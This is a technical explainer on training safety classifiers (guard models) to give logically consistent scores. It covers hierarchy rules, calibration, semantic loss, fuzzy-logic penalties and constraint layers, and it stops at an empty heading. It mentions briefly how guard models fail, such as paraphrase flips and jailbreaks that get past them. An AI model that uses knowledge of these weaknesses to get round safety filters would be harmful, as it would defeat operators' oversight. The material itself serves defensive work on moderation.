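# Enforcing logical consistency between related safety classifiers during training

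## What does it mean for safety classifiers to be consistent?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a response or part of one for a kind of harm, such as hate speech, violence or self-harm. Researchers also call these classifiers guard models or guardrails. Companies that run chatbots use them to check both requests and answers, and a high score can block a request before the chatbot answers it or an answer before the user reads it. One system usually scores the same text for many harms at once, and the correct answers are logically related. Instructions for self-harm are a kind of self-harm content, so a system that reports the instructions but no self-harm content must be wrong about one of them. Consistency training builds these relationships into how a classifier learns, so that contradictory answers become rare or impossible.

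OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation service, describes a typical output. For each of 13 categories, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag, the verdict. A threshold converts the score into the verdict, so at a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.7 becomes a yes. Each output with its own score is called a head, and several heads may share one network. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier OpenAI model with eight heads, each a small network on top of the same language model. The developers compared this design with a single deeper network that had eight outputs, and found that separate heads interfered less with one another and needed fewer parameters. Hive's *Text Moderation* describes a commercial classifier of the same type, in which each head classifies independently.

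Many newer guard models have no separate heads in this sense. They are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe" and then, for unsafe text, the name of a category. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain how to get a score from such a model by rescaling its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" to sum to 1.

Operators need finer distinctions than a single score for "harmful" can give, although a single score would avoid most contradictions. Markov and colleagues mention educational products, which have to control some kinds of content more tightly than others. They also separate degrees of severity, because a call to kill the members of a group can have different repercussions from a claim that they are dishonest. Subcategories also reduced disagreement among the people who labelled the training data.

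### A contradiction in verdicts and in probabilities

Suppose a classifier scores a text 0.7 for "self-harm instructions" and 0.4 for "self-harm", and both thresholds are 0.5. The text then counts as self-harm instructions but not as self-harm. These verdicts are inconsistent because "self-harm instructions" is a child category of "self-harm", so any text that belongs to the child must also belong to the parent. An operator who blocks on the child category would stop this text, while one who blocks on the parent would let it through.

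The scores also cannot be valid probabilities, whatever the thresholds. Under the rule, a text belongs to both categories, to the parent only, or to neither. The child's probability is the probability of the first case, and the parent's is the sum of the first two. If the child has probability 0.7 and the parent has 0.4, "parent only" must have probability −0.3, which is impossible. Scores are coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution that obeys the rules. For a parent and a child, this means the child's score cannot exceed the parent's.

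Verdicts can be consistent even when the scores behind them are incoherent, and coherent scores can still produce contradictory verdicts. If the operator lowers both thresholds to 0.3, both verdicts become yes and no longer contradict each other, but the scores remain incoherent. Conversely, a child score of 0.35 and a parent score of 0.45 are coherent, but they produce contradictory verdicts if the threshold is 0.3 for the child and 0.5 for the parent. OpenAI's guide includes a sample output with slightly incoherent scores. It gives a frame from a war film 0.0022 for threatening harassment and 0.0012 for harassment. This had no practical effect because both scores were tiny and neither category covers images.

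If every head gave the true probability for each text, the rule would hold without any enforcement. So when scores violate the rule, at least one of them must be wrong, though the violation doesn't show which.

### Other relations between classifiers

Child and parent are the simplest case. Other links between safety judgments also translate into limits on the scores.

| Relation | Example | Condition for coherent scores |
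|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | Threatening harassment is harassment | Child ≤ parent |
| Category and overall verdict | Self-harm content is unsafe | "Unsafe" ≥ the highest category score |
| Ordered severity | Content at level 4 or above is also at level 3 or above | "At least 4" ≤ "at least 3" |
| Mutual exclusion | An item is "suicide promotion" or "health risks", never both | The scores add up to at most 1 |
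| Prompt and response | A response that fulfils a harmful request is harmful | Response ≥ prompt + fulfilment − 1 |
| Part and whole | A response with a harmful passage is harmful | Whole ≥ the highest passage score |

A classifier's verdicts on single rules can often conflict with its overall verdict. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judge models, which are language models that decide whether a conversation breaks a set of rules. They asked each judge about every rule separately and then about the whole set. The answers conflicted in roughly 10–30% of 500 scenarios with two rules, and in 40–80% with 57 rules. Some of that growth is expected because more questions give more chances for error. If a judge wrongly reports a breach 1% of the time, independently for each rule, then 57 separate questions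 produce at least one false alarm in 44% of cases. But for 65–79% of individual rules, the verdict also shifted significantly between the two settings, nearly always towards leniency when the judge saw the full set.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) orders severity on one five-level scale for images, requests and responses, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. Whether categories are mutually exclusive depends on how the developers define them. *Shieldstral* (2026) has an evaluation taxonomy of 52 narrow categories that don't overlap, so that each item fits exactly one. In Hive's classifier, a message can belong to several classes, so enforcing mutual exclusion would suppress correct answers.

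A harmful prompt does not imply a harmful response, because the response is often a harmless refusal. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) separates prompt moderation, which asks whether the request is unsafe, from response moderation, which asks whether the response is unsafe given the request. The rule in the table needs a third judgment, of whether the response fulfils the request. OpenAI scores input and output separately, and warns that a refusal may still be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

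A rule that links a text's label to the labels of its parts holds only if the classifier judges each part in context. For example, Markov and colleagues reproduce a training sentence warning that threatening to kill all immigrants will get a person jailed. The sentence is labeled "not hateful", although a few of its words would be hateful on their own.

### Definitions and regularities

Some consistency rules are true by definition, while others usually hold but have exceptions. OpenAI defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so every example of it is also an example of harassment. It is less clear that everything in "self-harm/intent" belongs to the broader self-harm category, though the name suggests it does. The subcategory covers people who say they are harming themselves or intend to, and the broader category covers content that "promotes,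 encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Someone who tells a chatbot about such a plan arguably does none of these, so a developer who enforces the rule here is deciding a question that the definitions leave open. The rule is much safer for self-harm instructions, because it is hard to explain how to commit an act without depicting or encouraging it.

Context can also change what a rule means. Liao and colleagues cite the legal principle that a text must be read as a whole, so one provision may legitimately narrow a neighbouring one. In one of their cases, a chatbot says that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. One judge flagged a breach of the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but flagged no breach of any rule when given the full set. The difference could be a mistake by the judge or a defensible reading of a vague rule.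 Training the judge and rewriting the rules each reduced such conflicts, so the researchers conclude that both the judge and the rules contributed to them. Violating a consistency rule that has exceptions is weaker evidence of error than violating one that is true by definition.

### Why separately trained heads contradict each other

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) notes that guard models generally treat their categories independently. In ordinary training, each head's loss compares its own score with its own label, and no term in the objective relates the heads to each other. Any difference in the heads' training data can then lead to scores that violate consistency.

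Rarity is one such difference. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, and a narrower category has even fewer examples. They filled gaps with text generated by a language model, so the head for a rare category may learn from material quite unlike its parent's. In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), all seven child categories have lower accuracy than their parents. For example, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, is 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.841 for self-harm. This measure tends to fall as a category gets rarer, so the gap overstates the difference in skill, but it still suggests that the child's score is often less reliable than the parent's.

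Training labels can also contradict each other. If an annotator marks a child category but forgets its parent, the data contains a violation. Datasets from different sources also follow different standards. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a guard model from Alibaba, relabelled its collected data under one policy, and some samples changed from safe to unsafe or vice versa. Wang and colleagues also found that three existing guard models frequently reached different verdicts on the same request or response.

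Thresholds can create contradictions even when the scores are consistent. Operators set the threshold for each classifier head separately, often choosing a stricter one for the worst harms. OpenAI warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration as it updates the model.

### Calibration and robustness

Consistency is only one property that an operator wants from the scores. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies: of the items it scores 0.8, about 80% are harmful. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items:

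ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total number of items. Suppose a classifier scores 100 texts, 50 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.2. In the first group, 35 texts are harmful, so confidence is 0.9, accuracy is 0.7 and the gap is 0.2. In the second group, 10 texts are harmful. The classifier labels all 50 "harmless" with confidence 0.8 and is right about 40 of them, so accuracy is also 0.8 and the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

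The Brier score is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the outcome, which is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones. Lower is better. A harmful text scored 0.9 contributes 0.01, and a harmless text with the same score contributes 0.81. Over the same 100 texts, the average is 0.205. A classifier that gave every text 0.45, the share of harmful texts, would have a perfect ECE of zero but be useless as a filter. Its Brier score would be worse, about 0.248, because the Brier score also depends on how well the classifier tells harmful texts from harmless ones, as *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes.

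Guard models have tended to be overconfident. Among the nine that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, the best average ECE was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Lek and colleagues report 8.75% for their own guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, on different test sets. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a guard that reasons before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, leaving almost no range in which to tune a threshold. For such a guard, coherent scores and consistent verdicts are nearly the same thing, but the distinction matters for other guards. The distinction between coherence and calibration also matters, because coherence concerns the scores for a single text, while calibration concerns frequencies over many texts. A well-calibrated head can therefore still take part in a violation on any one text.

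A classifier is robust if its verdict stays the same when the wording changes and the meaning does not. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives two polite refusals that a guard scored 0.98 and 0.41 for safety. At a threshold of 0.5, the first passes and the second counts as unsafe. The paper's flip rate is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. Deliberate attacks are a harder test because the attacker searches for wording that gets past the classifier. They can also damage calibration even when accuracy holds up. Liu and colleagues tested guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. One guard scored 92.8% on F1, which reflects both missed harms and false alarms, but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%.

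### Where developers can impose consistency

Developers can make the training labels consistent by adding the parent label wherever the child label occurs or by removing conflicting examples. The YuFeng-XGuard team filtered out part of its inconsistent samples, about 10% of the data. Developers can also change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that inconsistent predictions increase it. Pinneri and Louizos do this for paraphrases by penalising the distance between each paraphrase's score and a common target for the group.

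Developers can also enforce consistency in the network's output layer. Wang and colleagues compute one risk value for each item and compare it with four thresholds, each set a positive amount above the previous one. The thresholds therefore stay in order, and "at least level 4" can never score above "at least level 3". Finally, developers can leave the trained heads unchanged and adjust their scores afterwards. Kang and Li pass the scores through a separate probabilistic model of the rules, while a cruder method raises each parent's score to that of its highest-scoring child. Because these adjustments happen after training, developers can still inspect the original, contradictory scores.

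Contradictory scores may be worth keeping. Wang and colleagues sorted requests and responses by how three guards had voted, and the share of truly unsafe items rose steadily from unanimous "safe" through the disputed cases to unanimous "unsafe". Unlike linked heads, the guards were all answering the same question, but their disagreement did mark the uncertain cases. In the self-harm example, the rule is satisfied whether both heads score 0.7 or both score 0.4. If the text really contains instructions, scores of 0.7 catch it, but scores of 0.4 let it through with no contradiction left to prompt human review. Pinneri and Louizos saw a related effect when they trained towards the plain average of the paraphrase scores. Flips often fell furthest with this target, but scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy dropped. The central question is whether consistency training corrects the errors behind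 contradictory verdicts or only removes the disagreements that would have revealed them.

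## How is a logical rule turned into a training loss?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. After each batch, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A logical rule doesn't fit this procedure directly, because a pair of verdicts either breaks the rule or obeys it. If the score for "self-harm instructions" falls from 0.70 to 0.69 while "self-harm" stays at 0.40, the two verdicts still contradict each other at a threshold of 0.5, so a loss that counts contradictions doesn't change. Yang, Lee and Park (2022), in *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, point out that the gradient of such a loss is zero wherever it is defined, so the network learns nothing from it.

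Developers therefore replace the yes-or-no test of whether the rule is broken with a number that changes smoothly with the scores. Several formulas do this, and they differ in how severely they penalise the same violation and in which score they push hardest. The example throughout is a child score a = 0.7 and a parent score b = 0.4, under the rule "child implies parent".

### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic lets a statement be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. The function that stands for "and" is called a t-norm. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) sets out three common translations. The table adds a second version of "implies", which follows from the rows above it.

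| Statement | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| A and B | ab | min(a, b) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| A or B | a + b − ab | max(a, b) | min(1, a + b) |
| A implies B, read as "not A, or B" | 1 − a + ab | max(1 − a, b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| A implies B, as a residuum | min(1, b/a) | 1 if b ≥ a, otherwise b | min(1, 1 − a + b) |

When every score is exactly 0 or 1, all three columns agree with ordinary logic. The columns, and the two versions of "implies", differ only for scores in between. In ordinary logic, "A implies B" means the same as "not A, or B", and the fourth row applies the translations of "not" and "or" to that phrase. The residuum is the largest value that can be combined with *a* using "and" without the result exceeding *b*. It equals 1 whenever the parent scores at least as high as the child.

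In the example, the product reading of "not A, or B" gives 1 − 0.7 + 0.28 = 0.58, so the scores satisfy the rule to degree 0.58. The loss is the negative logarithm of this degree, −ln 0.58 = 0.545, and would be zero if the scores fully satisfied the rule.

The derivative of this loss is (1 − b)/0.58 = 1.03 with respect to the child's score and −a/0.58 = −1.21 with respect to the parent's. Gradient descent therefore lowers the child's score and raises the parent's, pushing slightly harder on the parent's. The formula uses only the two scores, not the text, so the child's score falls even when the text does contain instructions.

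### Semantic loss

Xu and colleagues reached the same number by a different route. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat the network's outputs as probabilities of independent events. A "world" is one complete assignment of true or false to every head. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of the worlds that obey the rules:

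L = −log Σ (over permitted worlds) [ Π p_i (heads true in that world) × Π (1 − p_i) (heads false in that world) ]

With two heads there are four worlds, and the rule forbids one of them.

| World | Probability | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Yes |
| Parent only | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Yes |
| Child only | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | No |

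The probabilities of the permitted worlds add up to 0.58, so the loss is again 0.545. The two methods agree for any a and b, because the sum ab + (1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b) simplifies to 1 − a + ab, which is the product translation.

The two methods give different losses when rules share a head. Suppose a second child, "self-harm intent", also scores 0.7. The product translation handles each implication separately and multiplies the results, which gives 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.336 and a loss of 1.09. Semantic loss adds the probabilities of the permitted worlds. Either the parent is true, with probability 0.4, or all three heads are false, with probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. The total is 0.454, which gives a loss of 0.79. The product translation gives a larger loss because it counts the parent's low score twice.

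Fuzzy translations depend on how a developer words a rule. "A and A" means the same as "A", but the product translation turns the first into a² and the second into a. Semantic loss is the same for all logically equivalent wordings. Xu and colleagues prove that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements. One requirement is that a rule fixing a single output must give the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers.

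Semantic loss penalizes some scores that are already coherent. If parent and child both score 0.5, the scores could come from a distribution in which the two categories always occur together, which never breaks the rule. But under the independence assumption the forbidden world has probability 0.25, so the loss is 0.288. The loss reaches zero only when the child scores 0 or the parent scores 1, which pushes the network towards overconfidence.

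### The hinge penalty and DL2

A simpler penalty is max(0, a − b), often called a hinge. It is 0.3 in the example and zero whenever the scores are coherent. It also equals the amount by which the Łukasiewicz translation falls short of 1, its value when the rule is fully satisfied: 1 − min(1, 1 − a + b) = max(0, a − b).

The hinge can also be interpreted in terms of probability, as a penalty on only the contradiction that the scores make unavoidable. Heads that score 0.7 and 0.4 must contradict each other at least 30% of the time, however the two events are correlated. If the events are independent, the figure is 42%. Semantic loss assumes independence, so it also penalises the extra 12 percentage points.

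DL2, which Fischer and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a small logic designed for training losses. It assigns 0 to a true statement and larger values to statements that are further from being true. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) restates its definitions: a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A product is zero if either factor is zero, so an "or" holds if either side does.

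DL2 has no "implies" operator, so a developer has to express the rule in another way, and the choice changes the loss. If the child's score is 0.7 and the parent's is 0.4, the constraint "the child's score is at most the parent's" gives the hinge loss, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The constraint "the child's score is 0, or the parent's is 1" gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is the probability that the child label is true and the parent label false if the two are independent. This second version penalises nearly all coherent scores, while the hinge penalises none of them.

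The next table compares four penalties on the example and on a coherent pair. The pushes are the sizes of the derivatives at a = 0.7 and b = 0.4.

| Penalty | Loss at 0.7 and 0.4 | Push down on child | Push up on parent | Loss at 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss, −ln(1 − a + ab) | 0.545 | 1.03 | 1.21 | 0.288 |
| Product residuum, max(0, ln a − ln b) | 0.560 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Gödel "not A, or B", −ln max(1 − a, b) | 0.916 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.693 |
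| Hinge, max(0, a − b) | 0.300 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two penalties are similar on the violation, but only the residuum gives the coherent pair zero loss. Gödel's version gives a gradient to only one score, because a maximum depends only on its larger term. A developer who only wants coherent scores has good reason to choose the hinge or the product residuum.

### Many rules at once

A real set of categories needs several rules to hold at once, and some translations of "and" give poor gradients in this case. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the problem for each t-norm. Under the Gödel t-norm, only the least satisfied rule receives a gradient. Under the Łukasiewicz t-norm, the gradient disappears once the rules' combined shortfall reaches 1. With 12 rules each satisfied to degree 0.9, the result is max(0, 10.8 −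 11) = 0, and small improvements to any rule leave it at 0. Under the product t-norm, a rule close to 0 can reduce the gradients of the others to almost nothing, though taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and largely avoids this. Developers can also avoid the problem by computing a hinge for each rule and adding the hinges.

No translation has every desirable property. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas showing that no operation on real numbers can represent "and" with all three of these properties. The first is that "A and A" equals "A". The second is that grouping does not matter when there are three or more statements. The third is that the result responds smoothly to an improvement in either statement, so that both receive a gradient.

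Semantic loss has a different problem, which is that the number of worlds doubles with each extra head. The 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation service make 8,192 worlds, and 52 categories would make about 4.5 quadrillion. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, note that computing the total is #P-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every set of rules.

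The usual remedy is to compile the rules into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates before training starts. To calculate the probability, the program feeds in the scores, multiplies at each "and" gate and adds at each "or" gate. This gives the right answer only if the inputs to each "and" gate involve different heads and the inputs to each "or" gate are never true together.

The rule "child implies parent" shows why the second property matters. If the rule is written as "not child, or parent", the circuit adds 0.3 and 0.4 to get 0.7, which is too high because it counts the "parent only" world, with probability 0.12, twice. If the rule is written as "not child, or both child and parent", the two branches never overlap, and the circuit gets the correct probability, 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58.

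Once a circuit exists, the time to compute the loss and its gradient grows in proportion to the circuit's size. In the worst case that size is exponential in the size of the rules, but Ahmed and colleagues say that practical rules usually have enough repeated structure to make compilation feasible. No compiler is needed for a parent with any number of children, because the probability is b + (1 − b) × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) and so on. Computation time is therefore a minor concern for a simple harm hierarchy, but a major one when many rules cut across categories.

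Yang and colleagues avoid counting worlds by rounding each score to 0 or 1 and checking the rules on the rounded values. They then compute the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. In the example, 0.7 becomes 1 and 0.4 becomes 0, so the rule fails and training adjusts both scores. The method targets contradictory verdicts rather than incoherent scores. Scores of 0.45 and 0.40, for instance, are incoherent but count as consistent because both round to 0.

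### The weight and unlabelled data

A constraint loss on its own would not teach a classifier to recognise harm, so developers add it to the ordinary loss:

total loss = classification loss + w × constraint loss

The weight w sets how much accuracy on the labels the training may give up for consistency. Suppose the example text contains self-harm instructions, so both labels are "yes". Cross-entropy then pushes both scores up, while semantic loss pushes the parent up and the child down. On the child's raw output, before the network converts it into a probability, the upward push is 0.30 and the downward push is 0.22 times w. If w exceeds about 1.4, this training step lowers the child's score even though its label is "yes".

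Xu and colleagues tuned the weight like any other setting. Flinkow and colleagues instead scaled it so that the gradients of the two losses had similar sizes, which prevents either loss from dominating simply because of its units.

The constraint loss depends only on the network's outputs, so developers can compute it on texts without labels. This makes it attractive for moderation, where unlabelled text is plentiful but examples of some harms are rare. Without a label, however, the direction of the correction depends on the formula and on what the network has already learned from labelled data.

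### What semantic loss achieved

Xu and colleagues first tested semantic loss on image classification, with the rule that exactly one class is correct. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they kept the labels of only 100 training images. Adding semantic loss on the unlabelled images raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. On FASHION, a set of clothing images, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 86.7%, again with 100 labels. With all the labels, accuracy hardly changed on either dataset, because the network's outputs already satisfied the rule on nearly all its training data.

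Most of the gain on MNIST came from making the model's predictions more confident rather than from the logical rule. Training with a general penalty on uncertain predictions, which contains no rule, reached 96.3% accuracy with the same 100 labels.

The researchers then chose two tasks with much harder rules. In one, a network had to mark the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid, and the marked edges had to form a valid path. In the other, it predicted how people would rank four types of sushi, given their ranking of six others, and the output had to be a valid ranking.

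| Task | Valid outputs | Entirely correct outputs | Correct individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, ordinary training | 7.0% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 83.1% |
| Rankings, ordinary training | 2.7% | 1.0% | 75.8% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 55.3% | 13.6% | 72.4% |

Semantic loss reduced contradictions and made far more outputs entirely correct, but it slightly lowered the accuracy of individual labels. Validity also became a weaker sign of correctness. About 80% of valid paths were correct after ordinary training, compared with 41% after training with semantic loss. For rankings, the share fell from 37% to 25%. Most of the outputs that became valid were still wrong, and a check for rule violations would no longer have caught them.

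### Consistency in language inference

Li and colleagues studied natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. They tested BERT, a language model widely used at the time, and imposed two kinds of rule. Symmetry means that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Transitivity means that if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z, with similar rules for other combinations. One BERT model scored about 90% on a standard test but broke this particular transitivity rule in about 46% of the unlabelled cases where it applied.

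The researchers used the product residuum to turn the rules into losses. The symmetry loss is the absolute difference between the log probabilities of contradiction for the two sentence orders. They applied it to labelled pairs with the sentences swapped and to 100,000 unlabelled pairs of image captions. For the transitivity loss, they used 100,000 caption triples. The loss weight was 1 for the swapped pairs, 0.00001 to 0.1 for the unlabelled pairs, and lower still for the triples. Larger weights made accuracy significantly worse.

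The global violation rate is the share of all cases that break a rule. The conditional violation rate counts only cases in which the "if" part of the rule holds. Both rates come from a separate set of unlabelled captions, and the baseline is a BERT model trained for the same number of rounds.

| Measure | Baseline | With consistency losses |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, global violations | 19.3% | 1.1% |
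| Symmetry, conditional violations | 59.7% | 25.5% |
| Transitivity, global violations | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Transitivity, conditional violations | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| Accuracy on the SNLI test set | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on the MultiNLI test set | 84.0% | 84.2% |

The model became much more consistent, while its test accuracy stayed about the same. Part of the improvement came from predicting "neutral" more often, which makes most of the rules irrelevant. In one run, the number of contradictions the model found among 100,000 caption pairs fell from 18,679 to 4,685. For the rule about P, H and Z, global violations fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, but conditional violations, which count only the cases where the rule applies, fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%.

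Li and colleagues argue that "neutral" is usually the right answer for randomly paired captions, which is plausible. But the captions had no labels, so the experiment can't show how many of the lost contradictions were mistakes. The researchers also warn that without labelled data, the two losses can push every prediction to "neutral".

### Agreement between coarse and fine heads

Image classifiers often have one head for broad classes and another for narrow ones, and each head spreads a total probability of 1 over its classes. A developer can then add up the narrow probabilities within each broad class and compare the totals with the broad head's own output. Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, penalise the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, it is

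JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p_i log(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log(q_i / m_i)

If the narrow head puts a total probability of 0.7 on a broad class and the broad head puts 0.4 on it, with the rest elsewhere, the divergence is 0.046. Swapping the two numbers gives the same result. Requiring the two totals to match is stricter than "child implies parent", which allows the parent to score higher than its children. It makes sense only if the narrow classes don't overlap and together cover the whole broad class. Harm categories often don't meet these conditions. For example, a text can be self-harm content without being instructions or a statement of intent, so a developer would need an extra "other self-harm" class.

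Garg and colleagues tested the divergence loss separately from the rest of their method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 object classes, it raised the error rate on narrow classes from 22.11% to 22.70%. On iNaturalist-19, which has 1,010 species, it lowered the rate from 36.48% to 36.23%. Mistakes became slightly less severe on both datasets, meaning the wrong answers were closer to the right ones in the hierarchy. The full method, which also aligns the internal weights of the two heads and separates the broad classes, reduced severity further and left the error rate close to its original level.

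In *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found larger benefits from a loss that also uses labels. The loss joins the outputs of all levels into one distribution and compares it with a target that divides the probability equally among the correct labels, one for each level. On photographs of aircraft labelled by maker, family and model, this raised the share of images with all three labels correct from 82.7% to 83.7%. Accuracy rose at every level, so no head improved at another's expense. But because the loss uses the correct labels, it is partly extra supervision, and developers can't use it on unlabelled data. When the researchers replaced it with a loss that infers the broad labels from the narrow predictions, the share was 82.9%.

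### Comparing the translations

Flinkow and colleagues compared several translations with their own, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations. In one test on clothing images, the rule was that the classifier should never score a garment higher as footwear than as its true class, or footwear higher as a garment. For each test image, a verification program tried to prove that no small change to the pixels would break the rule. It succeeded for 19% of images after ordinary training, 31% with DL2 and 87% with QLL, but it ran out of time on more than a third of the DL2 cases. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.2% with QLL.

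The second task was to recognise the visible faces of a die, with the rule that exactly one of each pair of opposite faces can be visible. Verified satisfaction was between 3% and 6% with the product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz losses, no better than the 6% with ordinary training, and only 15% with QLL. Flinkow and colleagues attribute QLL's advantage partly to gradients that continue after a rule is satisfied, but they call their small experiments purely demonstrative. The results concern deliberate changes to images, so they are weak evidence about which loss would best reduce contradictions on ordinary text.

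*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the choice of translation can matter less than where the rule enters the network. Its networks judged whether a small Sudoku made of digit images was valid. With the rules in the loss, the best of seven translations reached an average precision of 58%, compared with 53% for a network without rules. When the network instead recognised the digits and used the rules to calculate validity from them, the probabilistic, product and Gödel versions all exceeded 99%, while the Łukasiewicz version stayed at 50%. The researchers did not tune the weight on the constraint loss, which may have held back the networks trained with it. Sudoku also suits the second approach unusually well, because the digits fully determine the answer, whereas a self-harm score can't be calculated from its subcategories alone.

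Whatever its formula, a constraint loss acts only during training, so it makes contradictions on new text less likely but does not rule them out. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* that a network trained this way applies no rules when it makes predictions.

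## How can a network be built so that it cannot break the rule?

A constraint layer is the network's last step, which turns raw scores into scores that satisfy the rules. It runs on every text, both in training and in use, so it prevents contradictions on new text, which training with a constraint loss does not guarantee. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) proposed the best-known example, C-HMCNN, for categories that form a hierarchy.

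### Raising each parent to its highest descendant

C-HMCNN sets each category's final score to the highest raw score among that category and all its descendants. In the running example, "self-harm instructions" has a raw score of 0.7 and "self-harm" has 0.4, so both get a final score of 0.7. A parent's final score can never be lower than its child's, because the parent's maximum includes every score that the child's maximum includes.

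Adding this layer to an ordinary network damages the training. Suppose a text depicts self-harm but gives no instructions, so the parent label is "yes" and the child label is "no". The raw scores are 0.6 for the child and 0.3 for the parent, and the layer raises the parent to 0.6. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is then

L = −ln(1 − 0.6) − ln(0.6)

Both terms depend only on the child's raw score, so the parent's head receives no gradient, even though it was wrong about this text. The derivative with respect to the child's score is 1/0.4 − 1/0.6 = 0.83, so training lowers that score, but only a third as strongly as the child's own label would alone.

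With lower scores, training moves the child's score in the wrong direction. In Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's example, the raw scores are 0.3 for the child and 0.1 for the parent. The derivative of the loss with respect to the child's score is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3 = −1.90, so training raises the child's score even though that category doesn't apply. The loss is lowest when the child scores 0.5, and training moves the score towards that value from either side.

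Each further ancestor makes this worse. If "self-harm" has its own parent, "unsafe", whose raw score is also below 0.6, the derivative for the child becomes 2.50 − 2 × 1.67 = −0.83, so training raises even a score of 0.6. With n such ancestors, the child's score falls only if it is above n/(n + 1), which is 0.91 for ten ancestors.

The remedy is a modified loss. If a category's label is "yes", the loss takes the maximum over the category itself and only those descendants whose labels are also "yes":

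- label "yes": −ln(highest raw score among the category and its true descendants)
- label "no": −ln(1 − the category's final score)

In the example, the child is false, so it drops out of the parent's maximum and the loss becomes −ln(0.4) − ln(0.3).

| | Ordinary loss | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.43 | 2.12 |
| Derivative for the child's raw score | +0.83 | +2.50 |
| Derivative for the parent's raw score | 0 | −3.33 |

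Training now uses the full gradient to lower the child's score, and it raises the parent's score. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) proves that with this loss, the gradient for a category never pushes that category's score away from its label.

The proof assumes that the labels obey the hierarchy. Suppose an annotator marks "self-harm instructions" (the child) but forgets "self-harm" (the parent), and their raw scores are 0.7 and 0.4, respectively. The derivative of the loss with respect to the child's score is then −1/0.7 + 1/0.3 = +1.90, so training lowers the child's score even though it was right. Developers therefore need to repair such labels before training.

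### Delegation

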